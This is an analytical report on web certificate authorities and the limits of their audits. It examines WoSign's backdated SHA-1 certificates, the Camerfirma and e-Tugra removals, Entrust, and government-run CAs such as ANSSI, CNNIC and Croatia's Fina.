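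A CA uses a hash algorithm to compute a short digest of a certificate, then signs the digest. If an attacker can make two certificates with the same digest, the CA's signature on one is also valid for the other. The hash algorithm SHA-1 had become too weak to prevent this, so the Baseline Requirements banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. Some companies had old equipment that accepted nothing newer.

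Browsers enforced the ban on new SHA-1 certificates by rejecting any with a start date in 2016 or later. But the CA writes the start date, so it could sign a certificate in March 2016, date it December 2015, and browsers would accept it. Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom*, the main report on the investigation, concluded that WoSign had done this. Much of the evidence came from Thijs Alkemade of the security firm Computest.

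Investigators found 939 SHA-1 certificates made with a WoSign template that always set the same expiry date. Nearly all had start times during office hours on Chinese working days, with a gap at lunchtime, so staff were evidently issuing them by hand. However, 62 had start times spread over all 24 hours of Sunday 20 December 2015. Either staff had worked around the clock that Sunday, or software had changed the dates and kept the original times of day.

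Six of the 62 provided cryptographic proof of backdating. These were Extended Validation certificates, which Chrome displayed as such only if they carried timestamps from Certificate Transparency logs. To get a timestamp, a CA sends the certificate's contents to a log, which returns a signed timestamp. The CA puts this in the certificate before signing it, so it can't have signed the finished certificate before the time on the stamp. In these six, the timestamp was 10 to 28 days later than the start date. WoSign had issued 898 such certificates, and none of the others had a gap of more than 51 hours. Three of the six had timestamps from after the deadline, the latest from 18 January 2016.

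WoSign (2016) admitted in its final report to mis-issuing the six certificates, and blamed delays and a software bug. It maintained that nearly all the others were genuine 2015 orders.

Evidence from another CA, StartCom in Israel, made this hard to believe. A Symantec brand had issued Tyro, an Australian payment processor, a SHA-1 certificate that expired on 7 June 2016. Tyro got a replacement in May that used the newer algorithm. On 8 June, a SHA-1 certificate from StartCom for the same name appeared in the public logs. Its start date was 20 December 2015, a day when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade.

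Participants in the mailing-list thread that Markham opened with *WoSign and StartCom* (2016) found evidence against the possibility that Tyro had bought the certificate in December and kept it for six months. A notice to Tyro's customers on an Australian newsagents' blog, dated 2 June 2016, warned shops that Tyro's certificate was about to expire and that tills running old versions of Windows XP could not accept the new one. Rob Stradling of Comodo inferred that StartCom had not yet issued the SHA-1 certificate, since Tyro would otherwise already have had a solution.

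WoSign finally admitted to 64 backdated certificates, including Tyro's. It had issued some through a route built for backdating, and bugs had sent others through the same route. WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, had approved Tyro's.

The investigators used only public data. An auditor with access to WoSign's servers might have found the backdating by comparing certificates with signing records, but Mozilla doubted that WoSign kept detailed records that nobody could alter.

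Mozilla also thought that WoSign and StartCom had backdated certificates partly to avoid a qualified audit. They could have asked openly for an exception. In February 2016, the payment processor Worldpay did so for eight SHA-1 certificates, and browser makers let Symantec issue them and agreed to accept the resulting qualification in Symantec's audit report. The prospect of a qualified opinion discourages a CA from breaking the rules, but it also gives a CA that breaks them a reason to hide it.

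### The undisclosed purchase of StartCom

StartCom had used WoSign's system because WoSign owned StartCom. Markham (2016), in *WoSign's Ownership of StartCom*, traced the purchase through company records, beginning with StartCom CA Ltd, set up in Hong Kong in August 2015. By 1 November, WoSign owned all of StartCom through companies in Hong Kong and Britain.

Mozilla required CAs to report a change of ownership. Microsoft had a similar rule, which Serrano and colleagues say the sale violated. WoSign did not tell Mozilla about the sale, and when Mozilla asked, WoSign denied that anything had changed. In September 2016, it described the purchase as "an equity investment" and said the two companies operated independently, although WoSign's chief executive was StartCom's only director.

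The certificates contradicted this too. After StartCom's upgrade in December 2015, its serial numbers, like WoSign's, always began with a digit between 1 and 6. StartCom's quiet days moved from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday.

EY's Israeli office audited StartCom. Thayer wrote in *Ernst & Young Israel* that people had questioned the office's clean reports because of the number and severity of the problems that came to light.

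### Why Mozilla refused EY Hong Kong

Wilson (2016), in *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom*, announced on 13 October that Mozilla would stop trusting certificates from either CA with start dates after 21 October. Mozilla would also stop accepting audits by EY Hong Kong, WoSign's auditor. Mozilla (2016) confirmed the decision on 24 October.

The cut-off still relied on dates written by a CA that had falsified dates before, so Mozilla threatened to remove every root of both CAs immediately if anyone found more backdating. Markham thought people would notice a large number of backdated certificates, because both CAs had committed to logging everything they issued.

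Mozilla said EY Hong Kong had missed problems it should have found. The two it cited did not include the backdating or the purchase of StartCom.

- **Faults in nearly every certificate.** In April 2015, Google complained to WoSign about its certificates. Most or all of those it had issued to customers had missing or incorrect policy codes, which indicate the rules a CA followed. They also lacked a field that WoSign's own practice statement required. An auditor could have discovered this by comparing one certificate with the statement.
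- **Old software.** WoSign published a screenshot from the server that checked applicants, and a researcher, Paul Pearce, noticed a program that apparently dated from December 2011. Later versions had fixed 19 known vulnerabilities, none of them especially severe. WoSign's last audit included the network security rules, which require CAs to install recommended patches within six months.

These were good reasons, because a routine audit should find both kinds of fault even if the client is dishonest. Mozilla's procedure was less good, because in 2016 it went straight to refusal instead of following its own rules for serious oversights. Those rules said that the CA should be audited again and that the auditor should explain how it would avoid repeating the mistakes. The auditor risked losing its standing only if it failed to satisfy Mozilla. Mozilla had no chance to apply the rules in 2015,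 because Google had raised the problems only with WoSign.

Nick Lamb, a participant in the thread, asked Mozilla to inform EY Hong Kong and its parent organisation in London, and Markham replied that he would try to work out whom to tell. Thayer later recorded the ban in a Bugzilla entry, *Ernst & Young Hong Kong*, which was closed without a reply from the firm. Outsiders therefore don't know whether EY's staff never looked at a certificate or saw only ones that WoSign had selected.

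The ban is permanent and applies worldwide, but only to the Hong Kong office. Markham said that Mozilla might widen it if it found problems in audits by other EY offices. He let the Chinese CA CNNIC, which had just submitted an audit from the same office, continue with its application as long as another firm did its next audit.

Iñigo Barreira, StartCom's new chief executive, complained that the penalty was too severe. StartCom had kept control of its keys throughout, and he regarded the backdating as bad practice that had put no user at risk. Lamb answered that people who rely on a CA are entitled to expect it to follow all of its published policy, and that a CA cannot decide afterwards which parts concerned security. Lamb was right, because a CA that writes a false date on request has shown that it will sign false statements for customers.

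### How an auditor qualifies today

A WebTrust auditor needs a licence from CPA Canada, while an ETSI auditor needs national accreditation and membership of the Accredited Conformity Assessment Bodies' Council (ACAB'c).

Browser makers then do their own checks. If a CA sends in an audit statement itself, Mozilla asks the auditor to confirm that it is genuine. If Mozilla hasn't accepted the auditor before, it looks for the firm on the WebTrust website or a government website. If the firm claims to be accredited but isn't listed, Mozilla asks the accrediting organisation.

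These checks are good at catching forged reports and unlicensed firms, such as the one that audited Symantec's Mexican partner, but they reveal little about the quality of an auditor's work. On its auditor compliance page, Mozilla concedes that much depends on the individual auditors and the local office, and that nobody audits the auditors in a way that lets the public judge them easily. Mozilla has no policy setting its own requirements for auditors. In October 2026, EY Hong Kong was still the only firm on its list of auditors it refuses.

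### The client chooses, pays and sets the scope

A CA picks and pays its auditor and can switch firms the next year. It also largely decides what the auditor examines, as CrossCert, Symantec's Korean partner, did when it cut the number of intermediates the auditor would sample.

Honest CAs also get the audit scope wrong. Mozilla (2025) reported to the CA/Browser Forum that some CAs had misunderstood which certificates needed an audit. For example, an intermediate needs an email audit if it could issue email certificates, even if the CA never meant it to. In other cases, the CA and its auditor had never formally agreed on the scope. CAs responded by agreeing on the scope in writing before the audit and comparing their certificate lists with the browser makers' shared database. This is an improvement because it gives the auditor a list that doesn't come only from the client.

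Auditors have three main answers to the charge that they depend on their clients.

The first is liability. Auditors can be sued for poor work and must carry insurance. But a dishonest client such as WoSign is unlikely to sue its auditor for failing to expose it, and browser users who wanted to sue would face clauses in which auditors disclaim any duty to them.

Auditors also point to the bodies that set their standards. EY Hong Kong, for example, has to follow a quality management standard issued by the Hong Kong accountants' institute. EY's *Statement on the Effectiveness of the System of Quality Management* says the firm must run a system that gives it reasonable assurance that its staff meet professional standards. This is much like what a CA's managers claim under WebTrust and has the same weakness, since a firm with a sound system can still do a bad audit. The standard-setters aren't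 fully independent of the auditors either. Sleevi's *Whats Wrong With the Ecosystem* notes that someone at KPMG edited the banking standard from which the WebTrust criteria descend. It makes sense for auditors to help write the criteria because they know the subject, but they would also have to work under any stricter ones.

The last safeguard is review by the auditor's colleagues. In early 2016, CNNIC told Mozilla that EY's American WebTrust team was still reviewing its audit report. If the same team reviewed WoSign's reports, it also missed the faulty certificates. A reviewer who sees only the auditor's file will struggle to notice what the auditor never tested.

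The cases in which auditors lost acceptance don't support these answers very well. Mozilla refused EY Hong Kong after its own investigation, and Symantec refused EY's Korean and Brazilian offices after other people exposed the problems. In each case, an organization that relied on the reports acted. Thayer opened another entry, *Ernst & Young (Hanyoung) Korea*, about the Korean office's audits of CrossCert and of the Korean government's CA, and it was closed with no penalty. EY appears often here partly because it audits many CAs, and its Danish office wrote one of the reports that Thayer praised. A browser maker can therefore learn little about one office's work from the global firm's name.

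ETSI auditors are open to the same criticism. Thayer's *TÜViT* describes the German firm's audit of the CA T-Systems. From January 2018, every Extended Validation certificate that T-Systems issued contained an error. TÜViT's attestation covered the year to 17 May 2018 and did not mention the error, although checking any Extended Validation certificate from the last four months of that period would have revealed it. Ryan Sleevi complained, but TÜViT declined to withdraw T-Systems' certification. Mozilla did not ban TÜViT.

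None of this proves that an auditor deliberately went easy on a client to keep the fee. Missing an obvious error in every certificate looks more like a lack of technical knowledge. If the problem is that auditors depend on their clients for fees, browser makers should choose the auditor, or at least have the CA change firms regularly. But if the problem is competence, a new accounting firm that reads no certificates will do no better than the last one.

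Mozilla addressed both problems when WoSign sought to return. It required a security audit of the software that issued the certificates, and Markham recommended that Mozilla be able to approve the auditor. Wu (2017), of WoSign, announced that the new system had passed an examination on 27 June by Cure53, a security firm that Mozilla had approved. WoSign sent the full report to the browser makers and published a summary.

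Cure53 had access to the system's inner workings, which are much closer to where WoSign's flaws had been than a sample of paperwork is. Such audits can also miss flaws. According to SSLMate, a formal security audit missed a cryptographic flaw in the protocol that the free CA Let's Encrypt uses to issue certificates automatically, and Andrew Ayer found it before the service opened.

### TrustCor and the question of ownership

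TrustCor, a small CA registered in Panama, lost browsers' trust in 2022 without anyone showing that it had issued a bad certificate. That November, Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary wrote to Mozilla's mailing list about research he had done with Serge Egelman of the University of California, Berkeley. They had found that TrustCor shared its corporate officers with Measurement Systems, a company that had paid app developers to include code that secretly collected data from people's phones. The Washington Post reported the story at the same time. Reardon said he had no evidence that TrustCor was anything other than a competent CA.

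TrustCor denied wrongdoing and disputed what the links meant. Kathleen Wilson of Mozilla found its answers unsatisfactory, and on 30 November she announced that Mozilla would not trust certificates TrustCor issued after that day. She considered it unacceptable for a CA's ownership and operation to be closely tied to a company that distributed malware.

TrustCor had passed WebTrust audits, and the auditors may well have done them properly. The WebTrust criteria don't cover who a CA's shareholders are or what else its directors do, so this failure falls under "not asked", as does WoSign's purchase of StartCom. Reardon and Egelman found the links in company registers and in the code of phone apps, where an auditor of certificate controls has no reason to look.

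Browser makers can set their own rules on ownership, as Mozilla and Microsoft had done before the StartCom sale, but those rules depend on the CA to report a change. An auditor could check a CA's statement about its owners against company registers each year. This check would probably have exposed WoSign's purchase of StartCom, which was on record in Israel. It would have been less useful against TrustCor, because the officers' names were already public and the harm lay in what their other company did.

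## Camerfirma, e-Tugra and other authorities with long records of failure

After browsers stopped accepting new certificates from StartCom in late 2016, StartCom arranged for its customers to get certificates from Camerfirma, a CA in Madrid. Iñigo Barreira, StartCom's chief executive, checked the applicants and then told Camerfirma to issue the certificates. A StartCom customer posting as sam reported the arrangement in March 2017 in the Bugzilla entry *Camerfirma*. Mozilla asked Camerfirma to do every domain check itself, and in July the CA/Browser Forum banned CAs from leaving those checks to partners.

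This is the first of 26 entries in Mozilla's *CA/Camerfirma Issues*, a list that runs to January 2021. None of them records a break-in or an attacker deceiving a user, which makes Camerfirma very different from DigiNotar. Its failures were mostly small, but it kept repeating them while passing most of its audits.

### Twenty-six issues and the same few remedies

Most of the entries date from 2017 or later, though one fault went back to 2003. Serrano and colleagues had already counted 17 incidents under Camerfirma's root by early 2019, only one of which Camerfirma had reported itself. In December 2020, Camerfirma sorted most of Mozilla's entries under three overlapping headings:

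- **Supervision of other organisations (10 entries).** Several outside bodies ran intermediate CAs under Camerfirma's roots, including the bank Intesa Sanpaolo and the Portuguese CA Multicert. Multicert issued 174 certificates with a wrong field, revoked them, and then replaced them with certificates whose lifetime was too long.
- **Late revocation (11 entries).** In 2017, Camerfirma deliberately left some banned certificates for internal server names in force because its customer would not let it revoke them.
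- **Technical faults (12 entries).** In 2017, nothing in Camerfirma's software checked the domain names that its registration authorities typed in.

Camerfirma also gave similar explanations for different failures. In 2018, it failed to disclose two Multicert intermediates, said that the person responsible and their backup had both been unavailable, and appointed a second backup. In 2019, it supplied the wrong audits for Multicert and said that only one person dealt with the organisations running its intermediates. The same year, it blamed a staff shortage for a failure involving an intermediate that belonged to the government of Andorra, and appointed a backup.

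When asked why it had not revoked two certificates for internal names, Camerfirma said it had relied on its auditors to detect any breach. An outside audit is supposed to test a CA's own controls, but Camerfirma was using it as one of them. It also relied on audits to oversee its intermediates. After two of these turned out to have faulty status servers in 2017, Camerfirma promised to stop relying on audits alone, but in 2019 it admitted that it still largely did.

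Some of those audits were missing. Nobody audited the Andorran intermediate until 2018, because Camerfirma did not intend it for website certificates and so did not think it was in scope. Symantec and Sectigo made similar mistakes. An auditor's 2019 report on the Andorran intermediate listed several breaches.

### What the auditors reported

Three firms audited Camerfirma in turn.

| Period | Auditor and scheme | Result |
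|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2017 to 13 April 2018 | Auren, WebTrust | Qualified opinions with 14 exceptions |
| From 9 May 2018 | AENOR, ETSI | Certification, after Camerfirma had corrected major faults |
| 28 March 2019 to 5 March 2020 | CSQA, ETSI | "Successfully audited", with 17 incidents listed |
| 6 March 2020 to 5 March 2021 | CSQA, ETSI | No major faults, two lesser ones, at least 14 incidents listed |

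The WebTrust audit was the most informative. *Camerfirma*, a Bugzilla entry by martin_ja with the same title, lists Auren's 14 exceptions. Eight repeated faults already in Bugzilla, such as late revocations. The other six, one of them a duplicate, were new. The most serious, which Auren caught in the strict sense, was that Camerfirma's status server and its list of revoked certificates didn't match for a few certificates. The server sometimes returned "good" for a certificate on the list. Camerfirma admitted that it had had no manual or automatic control to compare the two.

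Mozilla then set two conditions. Camerfirma had to obtain point-in-time audits by the end of October 2018, with a statement from its managers that they had fixed each problem, and its next period audit had to cover the time from 14 April 2018, to leave no gap. Camerfirma agreed to both conditions and submitted the point-in-time reports, and Mozilla closed the entry.

Neither condition achieved its purpose. In 2019, Camerfirma revoked the wrong Multicert intermediate and then cancelled the revocation, which the rules do not allow. The investigation found that the status server and the revocation list disagreed again. The new period audit also began 25 days late. Camerfirma was moving from WebTrust to ETSI audits and had decided against paying for both at once. AENOR, its ETSI auditor, would not certify the company until it corrected major faults. AENOR had found serious problems, but the clearest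 public sign of them was the gap in audit coverage.

CSQA's *Audit Attestation for AC Camerfirma SA* (2020) listed the audit gap and the 2018 qualifications among its 17 incidents. According to the attestation, the examination included records from 22 November 2019 to 17 February 2020, less than three months of an audit period that lasted more than eleven months. CSQA promised to check at the next audit whether the remedies had worked in the long run.

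By the time of the next audit, Chrome and Mozilla had decided to drop Camerfirma's website certificates. CSQA's *Audit Attestation for AC CAMERFIRMA S.A* (2021), dated 12 May, nevertheless reported an audit "without critical findings". It listed two lesser faults. Camerfirma's plan for closing down left out some possibilities, such as bankruptcy, and its risk assessment left out some risks in issuing certificates, such as errors by the staff who identify applicants. Nine of the incidents on the list were still open.

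### Why a yearly verdict hides a pattern

Each of CSQA's reports may have been defensible. Suppose a CA makes an error, reports it and repairs it before its annual audit. The auditor tests the repair, finds that it works and passes the CA. If the CA then makes the same error through another part of its software and repairs that too, the next auditor can pass it again. The CA could make the same mistake every year for five years and get a good report each time.

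This happened at least once at Camerfirma. Every certificate it had issued since 2003 identified the issuing CA's key in a way that Mozilla's policy forbade. Camerfirma fixed its templates in November 2019, overlooked some of them, and repeated the fault in 2020. Its automatic checker did not notice because nobody had updated it to look for the fault. The recurrence appears in both of CSQA's lists, the second time as "resolved". (CSQA's criteria did not include Mozilla's policy, so the original fault probably belongs under "not asked".)

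ETSI attestations make such a history harder to see. Assessors issued them only after a successful audit, as Fiedler, Bouchet and Wanko (2018) confirmed to the CA/Browser Forum, so a series of attestations would always look like a series of successes. CSQA's lists of incidents were an improvement, since readers could at least compare one year with another.

Two other features of the Camerfirma audits had the same effect. The company had three auditors in about three years, so each new firm had to learn its history from documents. Intesa Sanpaolo, Infocert (Camerfirma's parent company) and Multicert ran intermediates that had their own audits, so the main report left out the organisations behind many of the failures.

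CSQA had promised to recheck Camerfirma's remedies, and it could have classed a recurring fault as major because it recurred. But audit criteria mostly concern controls, and browser makers objected largely to Camerfirma's conduct: slow answers, thin explanations and broken promises. Such conduct is easier to judge from several years of Bugzilla entries than from a month's visit, but whoever judges it has to be willing to consider the entries together. Mozilla told the CA/Browser Forum in June 2025 that it planned to ask CAs more follow-up questions and to discuss systemic problems in public when they went beyond a single incident.

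### Camerfirma's defence

Ben Wilson, by then at Mozilla, invited comments on the list of issues in the mailing-list thread *Summary of Camerfirma's Compliance Issues* (Wilson, 2020). Ramiro Muñoz replied for Camerfirma over the following weeks.

Muñoz mainly argued that Camerfirma's mistakes, such as a wrong character in a company's name or trouble with an audit date, had never caused anyone serious harm. He objected strongly when Ryan Sleevi called Camerfirma as bad as WoSign and DigiNotar, or worse. He was right that the comparison was unfair in one respect, because nobody is known to have been attacked through Camerfirma's failures, as people in Iran were through DigiNotar's.

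His claim that Camerfirma had never compromised its checks on applicants was wrong. Andrew Ayer pointed out that the company had issued a certificate for a domain that did not exist and ignored a domain owner's list of permitted CAs. One of the 26 issues was also a security risk. Camerfirma, like a number of other CAs, had created intermediates that could answer status queries on its behalf. Anyone holding an intermediate's key could report a revoked certificate as good, so revoking the intermediate would not help, and the only reliable fix was to destroy the key. Camerfirma said it had done so on 2 October 2020, with only its own staff as witnesses.

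Sleevi's better argument was about prediction. He compared Camerfirma to someone who defaults on a $100 loan and then asks to borrow $1 million, arguing that the bank only lost $100. Matt Palmer, another participant, observed that every CA starts with nothing bad having happened yet. Small faults matter because the same staff and software would have to cope with an intruder or a forged application. For the same reason, repeated faults count for more than the total number of faults. The total depends partly on how closely outsiders look and how honestly the CA reports, so it can penalise a candid CA. Neither factor explains a fault that returns after the CA has promised it won't.

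Muñoz counted 28 incidents from 2017 to 2020, 15 of them Camerfirma's own. Camerfirma's own incidents fell from five in 2017 to one in 2020, but the total, including those at the intermediates, stayed between six and eight a year. Sleevi took the figures as evidence that Camerfirma had failed to supervise the organisations it had vouched for.

Camerfirma's complaint about revocation was fairer. The rules generally give a CA no more than five days to revoke a faulty certificate, and sometimes only 24 hours. Muñoz said that reissuing a few hundred certificates was easy, but that critical customers such as Intesa Sanpaolo needed time to install them. In the health sector, the delay came from having to replace smartcards. Shutting down part of a bank's service over a misplaced colon would do more harm than good. But a customer that can't replace a certificate within five days when the fault is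 trivial can't do it after a thief has copied the key either. A CA that always agrees to a delay never finds out which customers have this problem, and those customers have no reason to prepare.

Camerfirma proposed further auditing as part of its remedy. It would check every active website certificate and choose the auditors of its intermediates itself. It also offered tighter automatic controls, and Sleevi noted that the community had been asking for many of them since 2017. Wayne Thayer recalled that in April 2018 Mozilla had rejected Camerfirma's newer roots and warned that trust in the older ones was in jeopardy. One participant argued against giving Camerfirma another last chance, because a CA that expected to be removed after its next incident would have a strong reason not to report it.

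### The decisions of 2021

On 25 January 2021, Google announced that Chrome would reject all of Camerfirma's website certificates, old and new, from version 90, due in April. Users would not be able to click past the warning. Mozilla followed on 4 February with *Action on Camerfirma Root CAs* (Wilson, 2021), and Camerfirma told Mozilla that it was leaving the website certificate business. Only one of Wilson's seven reasons, the 25-day gap, concerned an audit. The others included missed deadlines for new rules, faults at the intermediates, late incident reports and incomplete answers. Mozilla (2021) told the CA/Browser Forum that it had reached its conclusion after reviewing the Bugzilla history and holding a public discussion.

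At the end of March, Google postponed the block because several Spanish and Portuguese government websites about COVID-19 had not yet replaced their certificates. The sites' operators had asked for one or two more weeks. Sleevi said Google would normally have refused such requests. He set Chrome 91 as the deadline for the block.

Mozilla continued to accept email certificates from two of Camerfirma's roots. *Audit Attestation 2026/5686 issued to AC Camerfirma S.A* (CSQA, 2026) confirms that the company's other services are still audited.

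### e-Tugra: default passwords on the internet

Browsers stopped trusting the Turkish CA e-Tugra because of one security incident and e-Tugra's response to it. In November 2022, the security researcher Ian Carroll used default passwords to get into two of its administrative systems, which anyone could reach over the internet. The systems held customers' personal details and records of checks on applicants, and appeared to affect how e-Tugra confirmed that applicants controlled their domains. Carroll stressed how trivial the flaws were in *Security concerns with the e-Tugra certificate authority* (2022). He couldn't properly test the customer panel because it refused foreign credit cards, but he noted that many CAs let customers reissue certificates through such panels without another check.

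Carroll first wrote to e-Tugra early on 13 November and got no reply, but its administrative systems later disappeared from the internet. He reported a second set of problems that evening. The network security rules give a CA 96 hours to deal with a critical vulnerability. Carroll published without waiting for e-Tugra's approval because he thought the risk to everyone else justified it.

According to e-Tugra's incident report, which ahmed filed in Bugzilla (*E-Tugra*), the company learned of the problem from Carroll's email, so neither its own monitoring nor an auditor had raised it first. Carroll complained that much of e-Tugra's response dealt with matters such as access to its HSMs, which had little to do with what he had found. As at DigiNotar, an attacker might not have needed to steal the key.

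Browser makers required e-Tugra to have current audits, including one against the network security rules. If the systems with default passwords were already online at the last audit, the auditors' failure to catch the passwords was a serious lapse, since trying a default password takes about a minute. SSL.com, another CA, faced questions in Bugzilla about why it had not detected the weaknesses when it assessed e-Tugra as a customer.

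Chrome removed e-Tugra in 2023. Feisty Duck's *Four CA Stories* attributes the removal to both the incident and e-Tugra's handling of it. In a thread called *Review of e-Tugra's Inclusion in Mozilla’s Root Store*, Mozilla asked the community whether to remove the roots, citing Carroll's access to e-Tugra's email and document storage among its concerns. Mozilla removed them later that year, after Chrome had.

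### Entrust, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock

In June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, a much larger CA than Camerfirma or e-Tugra. Entrust had issued thousands of Extended Validation certificates without a required link to its practice statement. After learning of the error, it kept issuing them for a time and delayed revoking them, arguing that the fault was harmless and that revocation would hurt its customers. Google cited a pattern of compliance failures, unmet commitments to improve and a lack of measurable progress. Mozilla also decided to stop accepting new Entrust certificates, saying that the company's latest promises resembled those it had made in 2020 and then broken.

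Google gave the same reasons in May 2025 for dropping Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese phone company that is partly state-owned, and the Hungarian CA Netlock. All three companies had completed the required audits, and Google did not rely on an audit result in any of these cases. Chrome still accepts their older certificates. It determines a certificate's age from its Certificate Transparency timestamps rather than its start date, which a CA can falsify, as WoSign did.

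These cases help in judging Muñoz's other complaint, that browser makers are harder on small CAs. Sleevi had counted fewer than 10,000 valid website certificates under Camerfirma's roots and inferred that removing the roots would carry very little practical risk. Muñoz answered that deciding by size could favour monopolies. Camerfirma got about 11 weeks' notice, and its existing certificates lost trust along with new ones. Entrust got more than four months' notice, and Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock got about two. Existing certificates from all three stayed trusted. Symantec's customers had up to 19 months.

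Part of the difference has a good explanation, since replacing millions of certificates takes longer than replacing a few thousand. Google also said that its treatment of Camerfirma reflected the technical options it had at the time. Browsers eventually stopped trusting Symantec and Entrust despite their size. But they still trust Sectigo, which Sleevi criticised severely in the same year that he argued for dropping Camerfirma, and which has since taken over Entrust's public certificate business. Sectigo may well have responded better afterwards. Even so, browser makers probably find it harder to drop a CA with millions of certificates than one with a few thousand, and nobody has published a standard for how many repeated failures are too many.

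## Certificate authorities run by governments

The Taiwanese state owns part of Chunghwa Telecom, one of the CAs that Chrome dropped in 2025. Other CAs are government agencies, or answer to a ministry that also licenses them. A browser maker can threaten a company's revenue, but an agency may have little revenue to lose. The official who decides how much to reveal about a failure may also work for the same government as the people who caused it.

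In four cases, a state body issued certificates for names it had no authority over, or let someone else do so.

| State body | Exposed | Known false certificates | Who found them | The audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSSI, France | December 2013 | For several Google domains | Google | Played no part |
| National Informatics Centre, India | July 2014 | Four admitted, but Google knew of more | Google | Failure exposed within about a week |
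| CNNIC, China | March 2015 | For Google and probably other domains | Google | Failure exposed within days |
| Fina, Croatia | September 2025 | 13, and others with invalid names | Outside researchers | Yearly ETSI audits missed the practice |

### France: an intermediate in an office device

In 2013, France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, ran a root CA that browsers trusted, and the French Treasury had a CA under that root. Google's *Further improving digital certificate security* (2013) reports that Google learned late on 3 December of unauthorized certificates for several of its domains. Google traced them to an intermediate under ANSSI's root, blocked the intermediate in Chrome, and then told ANSSI and the other browser makers.

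Somebody had put the intermediate's key in a commercial device that inspects encrypted traffic. Such a device works roughly as follows.

1. An employee opens her webmail, and the request goes to the device at the edge of the office network.
2. The device connects to the webmail site itself and decrypts the reply.
3. It makes a new certificate in the site's name, signs it with its own key and shows it to the employee's browser, which accepts it.

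Employers that do this normally create a private root and install it only on their own computers. This device signed certificates with a key that chained to a publicly trusted root, so browsers everywhere would have accepted them.

In the SSL Observatory mailing list thread *New bad Google MITM cert*, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that Google had caught the certificates through pinning. Pinning, an extra check in Chrome, had also exposed the attack on DigiNotar's victims. Schoen guessed that a single organisation had wanted to watch its own employees.

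Google accepted that the people on the network knew about the inspection. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Browsers Block an Improperly Issued Certificate* quotes ANSSI's statement, which blamed human error during work to strengthen the finance ministry's security. According to Threatpost, ANSSI also claimed that the mistake had not affected the security of the French government or the public. This may well be true, but ANSSI was judging an error in its own hierarchy, and outsiders could not check who had access to the key. Google later limited ANSSI's root in Chrome to the domains of France and its overseas territories.

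### India and China: who counts the false certificates

India's Controller of Certifying Authorities, a government office, licenses the country's CAs and runs the root above them. One of those CAs belonged to the National Informatics Centre (NIC), the government's computing service. In July 2014, Google found false certificates from NIC for Google domains. Indian officials said that someone had compromised NIC's issuance process and that NIC had issued only four false certificates, for Google and Yahoo domains. But Google knew of others, and SSLMate concludes that the scope of the breach is unknown.

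The Controller had approved NIC and then had to investigate it, and both were part of the same government. The only official count of the false certificates in India came from the Controller, and it was wrong. The error doesn't prove that anyone hid anything, since DigiNotar, a private company, couldn't count its false certificates either.

Microsoft's products trusted the Indian root, but Firefox did not. Chrome responded by limiting the root to a short list of Indian domains. Serrano and colleagues cite a machine-learning method by Dong and colleagues that later identified the false Indian certificate immediately from network data, so outsiders can detect some certificates of this kind without the CA's help.

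CNNIC, the Chinese body that administers the .cn domain, gave the Egyptian company MCS Holdings an intermediate certificate in March 2015. MCS was supposed to use it only for its own domains, but put the key in a traffic-inspection device, as the French had, and the device made certificates for Google's domains. According to SSLMate, MCS had no practice statement and none of the equipment needed to run a CA, and CNNIC broke its own practice statement by issuing the intermediate. Within weeks, Google and Mozilla stopped accepting new certificates from CNNIC.

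An annual audit had little chance of catching either failure in time. NIC's false certificates were about a week old when Google noticed them, and CNNIC's intermediate was days old, so under this report's definitions the auditors neither caught nor missed either failure. A good audit might have found the weakness in NIC's issuance process, but NIC's auditors answered to the Controller's scheme.

Commercial CAs have made the same mistake with intermediate certificates. According to SSLMate, the Turkish company TurkTrust accidentally gave intermediates to two customers in 2011 by applying settings from its test system to its live one. Sixteen months later, one of the intermediates was used to issue a false certificate for google.com.

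### Venezuela: a regulator at the top of the chain

SUSCERTE, Venezuela's national regulator of electronic certification, owns the state root. It certifies other CAs, which deal with the public. A browser that accepted SUSCERTE's root would accept every CA the regulator approved, now or later, without having examined any of them.

Mozilla calls an applicant of this kind a "Super CA" and puts its application on hold until each CA beneath it has applied separately and been accepted. In Venezuela, Mozilla trusted PROCERT, one of the lower CAs, directly and did not include the state root. In 2017, outside researchers found that PROCERT had issued certificates with many faults, including names it could not have checked. Mozilla removed PROCERT without having to make a decision about the regulator.

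This is a good rule. The alternative was to accept a government's licence in place of an audit, and the Indian case shows what can happen then. But the rule only stops new state roots from bringing in unexamined CAs, and browser makers must do much of the examining themselves.

### Croatia: thirteen test certificates

Fina is Croatia's state financial agency, and the Croatian government's *Trust services* page lists it as an authorised issuer of certificates. Its case is the best evidence on audits of a state CA, because its failure lasted 18 months and it had to explain the failure publicly.

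The American company Cloudflare uses the address 1.1.1.1 for a service that translates website names into network addresses. Devices that encrypt these lookups expect a certificate for 1.1.1.1. On 3 September 2025, Zhang reported on Mozilla's mailing list that Fina had issued several such certificates and that three were still valid (*Incident Report*, 2025). Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) lists twelve, the earliest from February 2024. Fina also issued one for 2.2.2.2, an address that belongs to Oracle.

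Fina said its staff had made all thirteen certificates to test the live system and had typed in the addresses by mistake. It also said the private keys had never left its premises and that staff had destroyed them. Cloudflare found no sign of an attack but said it could not verify what had happened to the keys. An attacker would also have needed victims whose devices trusted Fina, which mostly meant Windows users, because Apple, Google and Mozilla did not include its root certificate. Fina had applied to Mozilla years earlier, and Mozilla still lists the request (pma, *Add Fina Root CA certificate*) as awaiting verification.

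Fina's test certificates resemble Symantec's, but according to miroslav.perincic in *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Fina's published practice statement had allowed such certificates on the live system since June 2019. In the same statement, Fina promised to follow the Baseline Requirements, which forbid a CA to certify an address without checking who controls it. Fina's internal reviewers checked a sample of customers' certificates and left out the test certificates.

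Outside assessors visited every year. Bureau Veritas's 2020 attestation covered website certificates and reported no critical faults. Fina's *Legislation, Documents and Conformance Certificates* lists an attestation dated 23 June 2025, when eight of the twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 already existed. The clause nevertheless stayed in the practice statement until November 2025.

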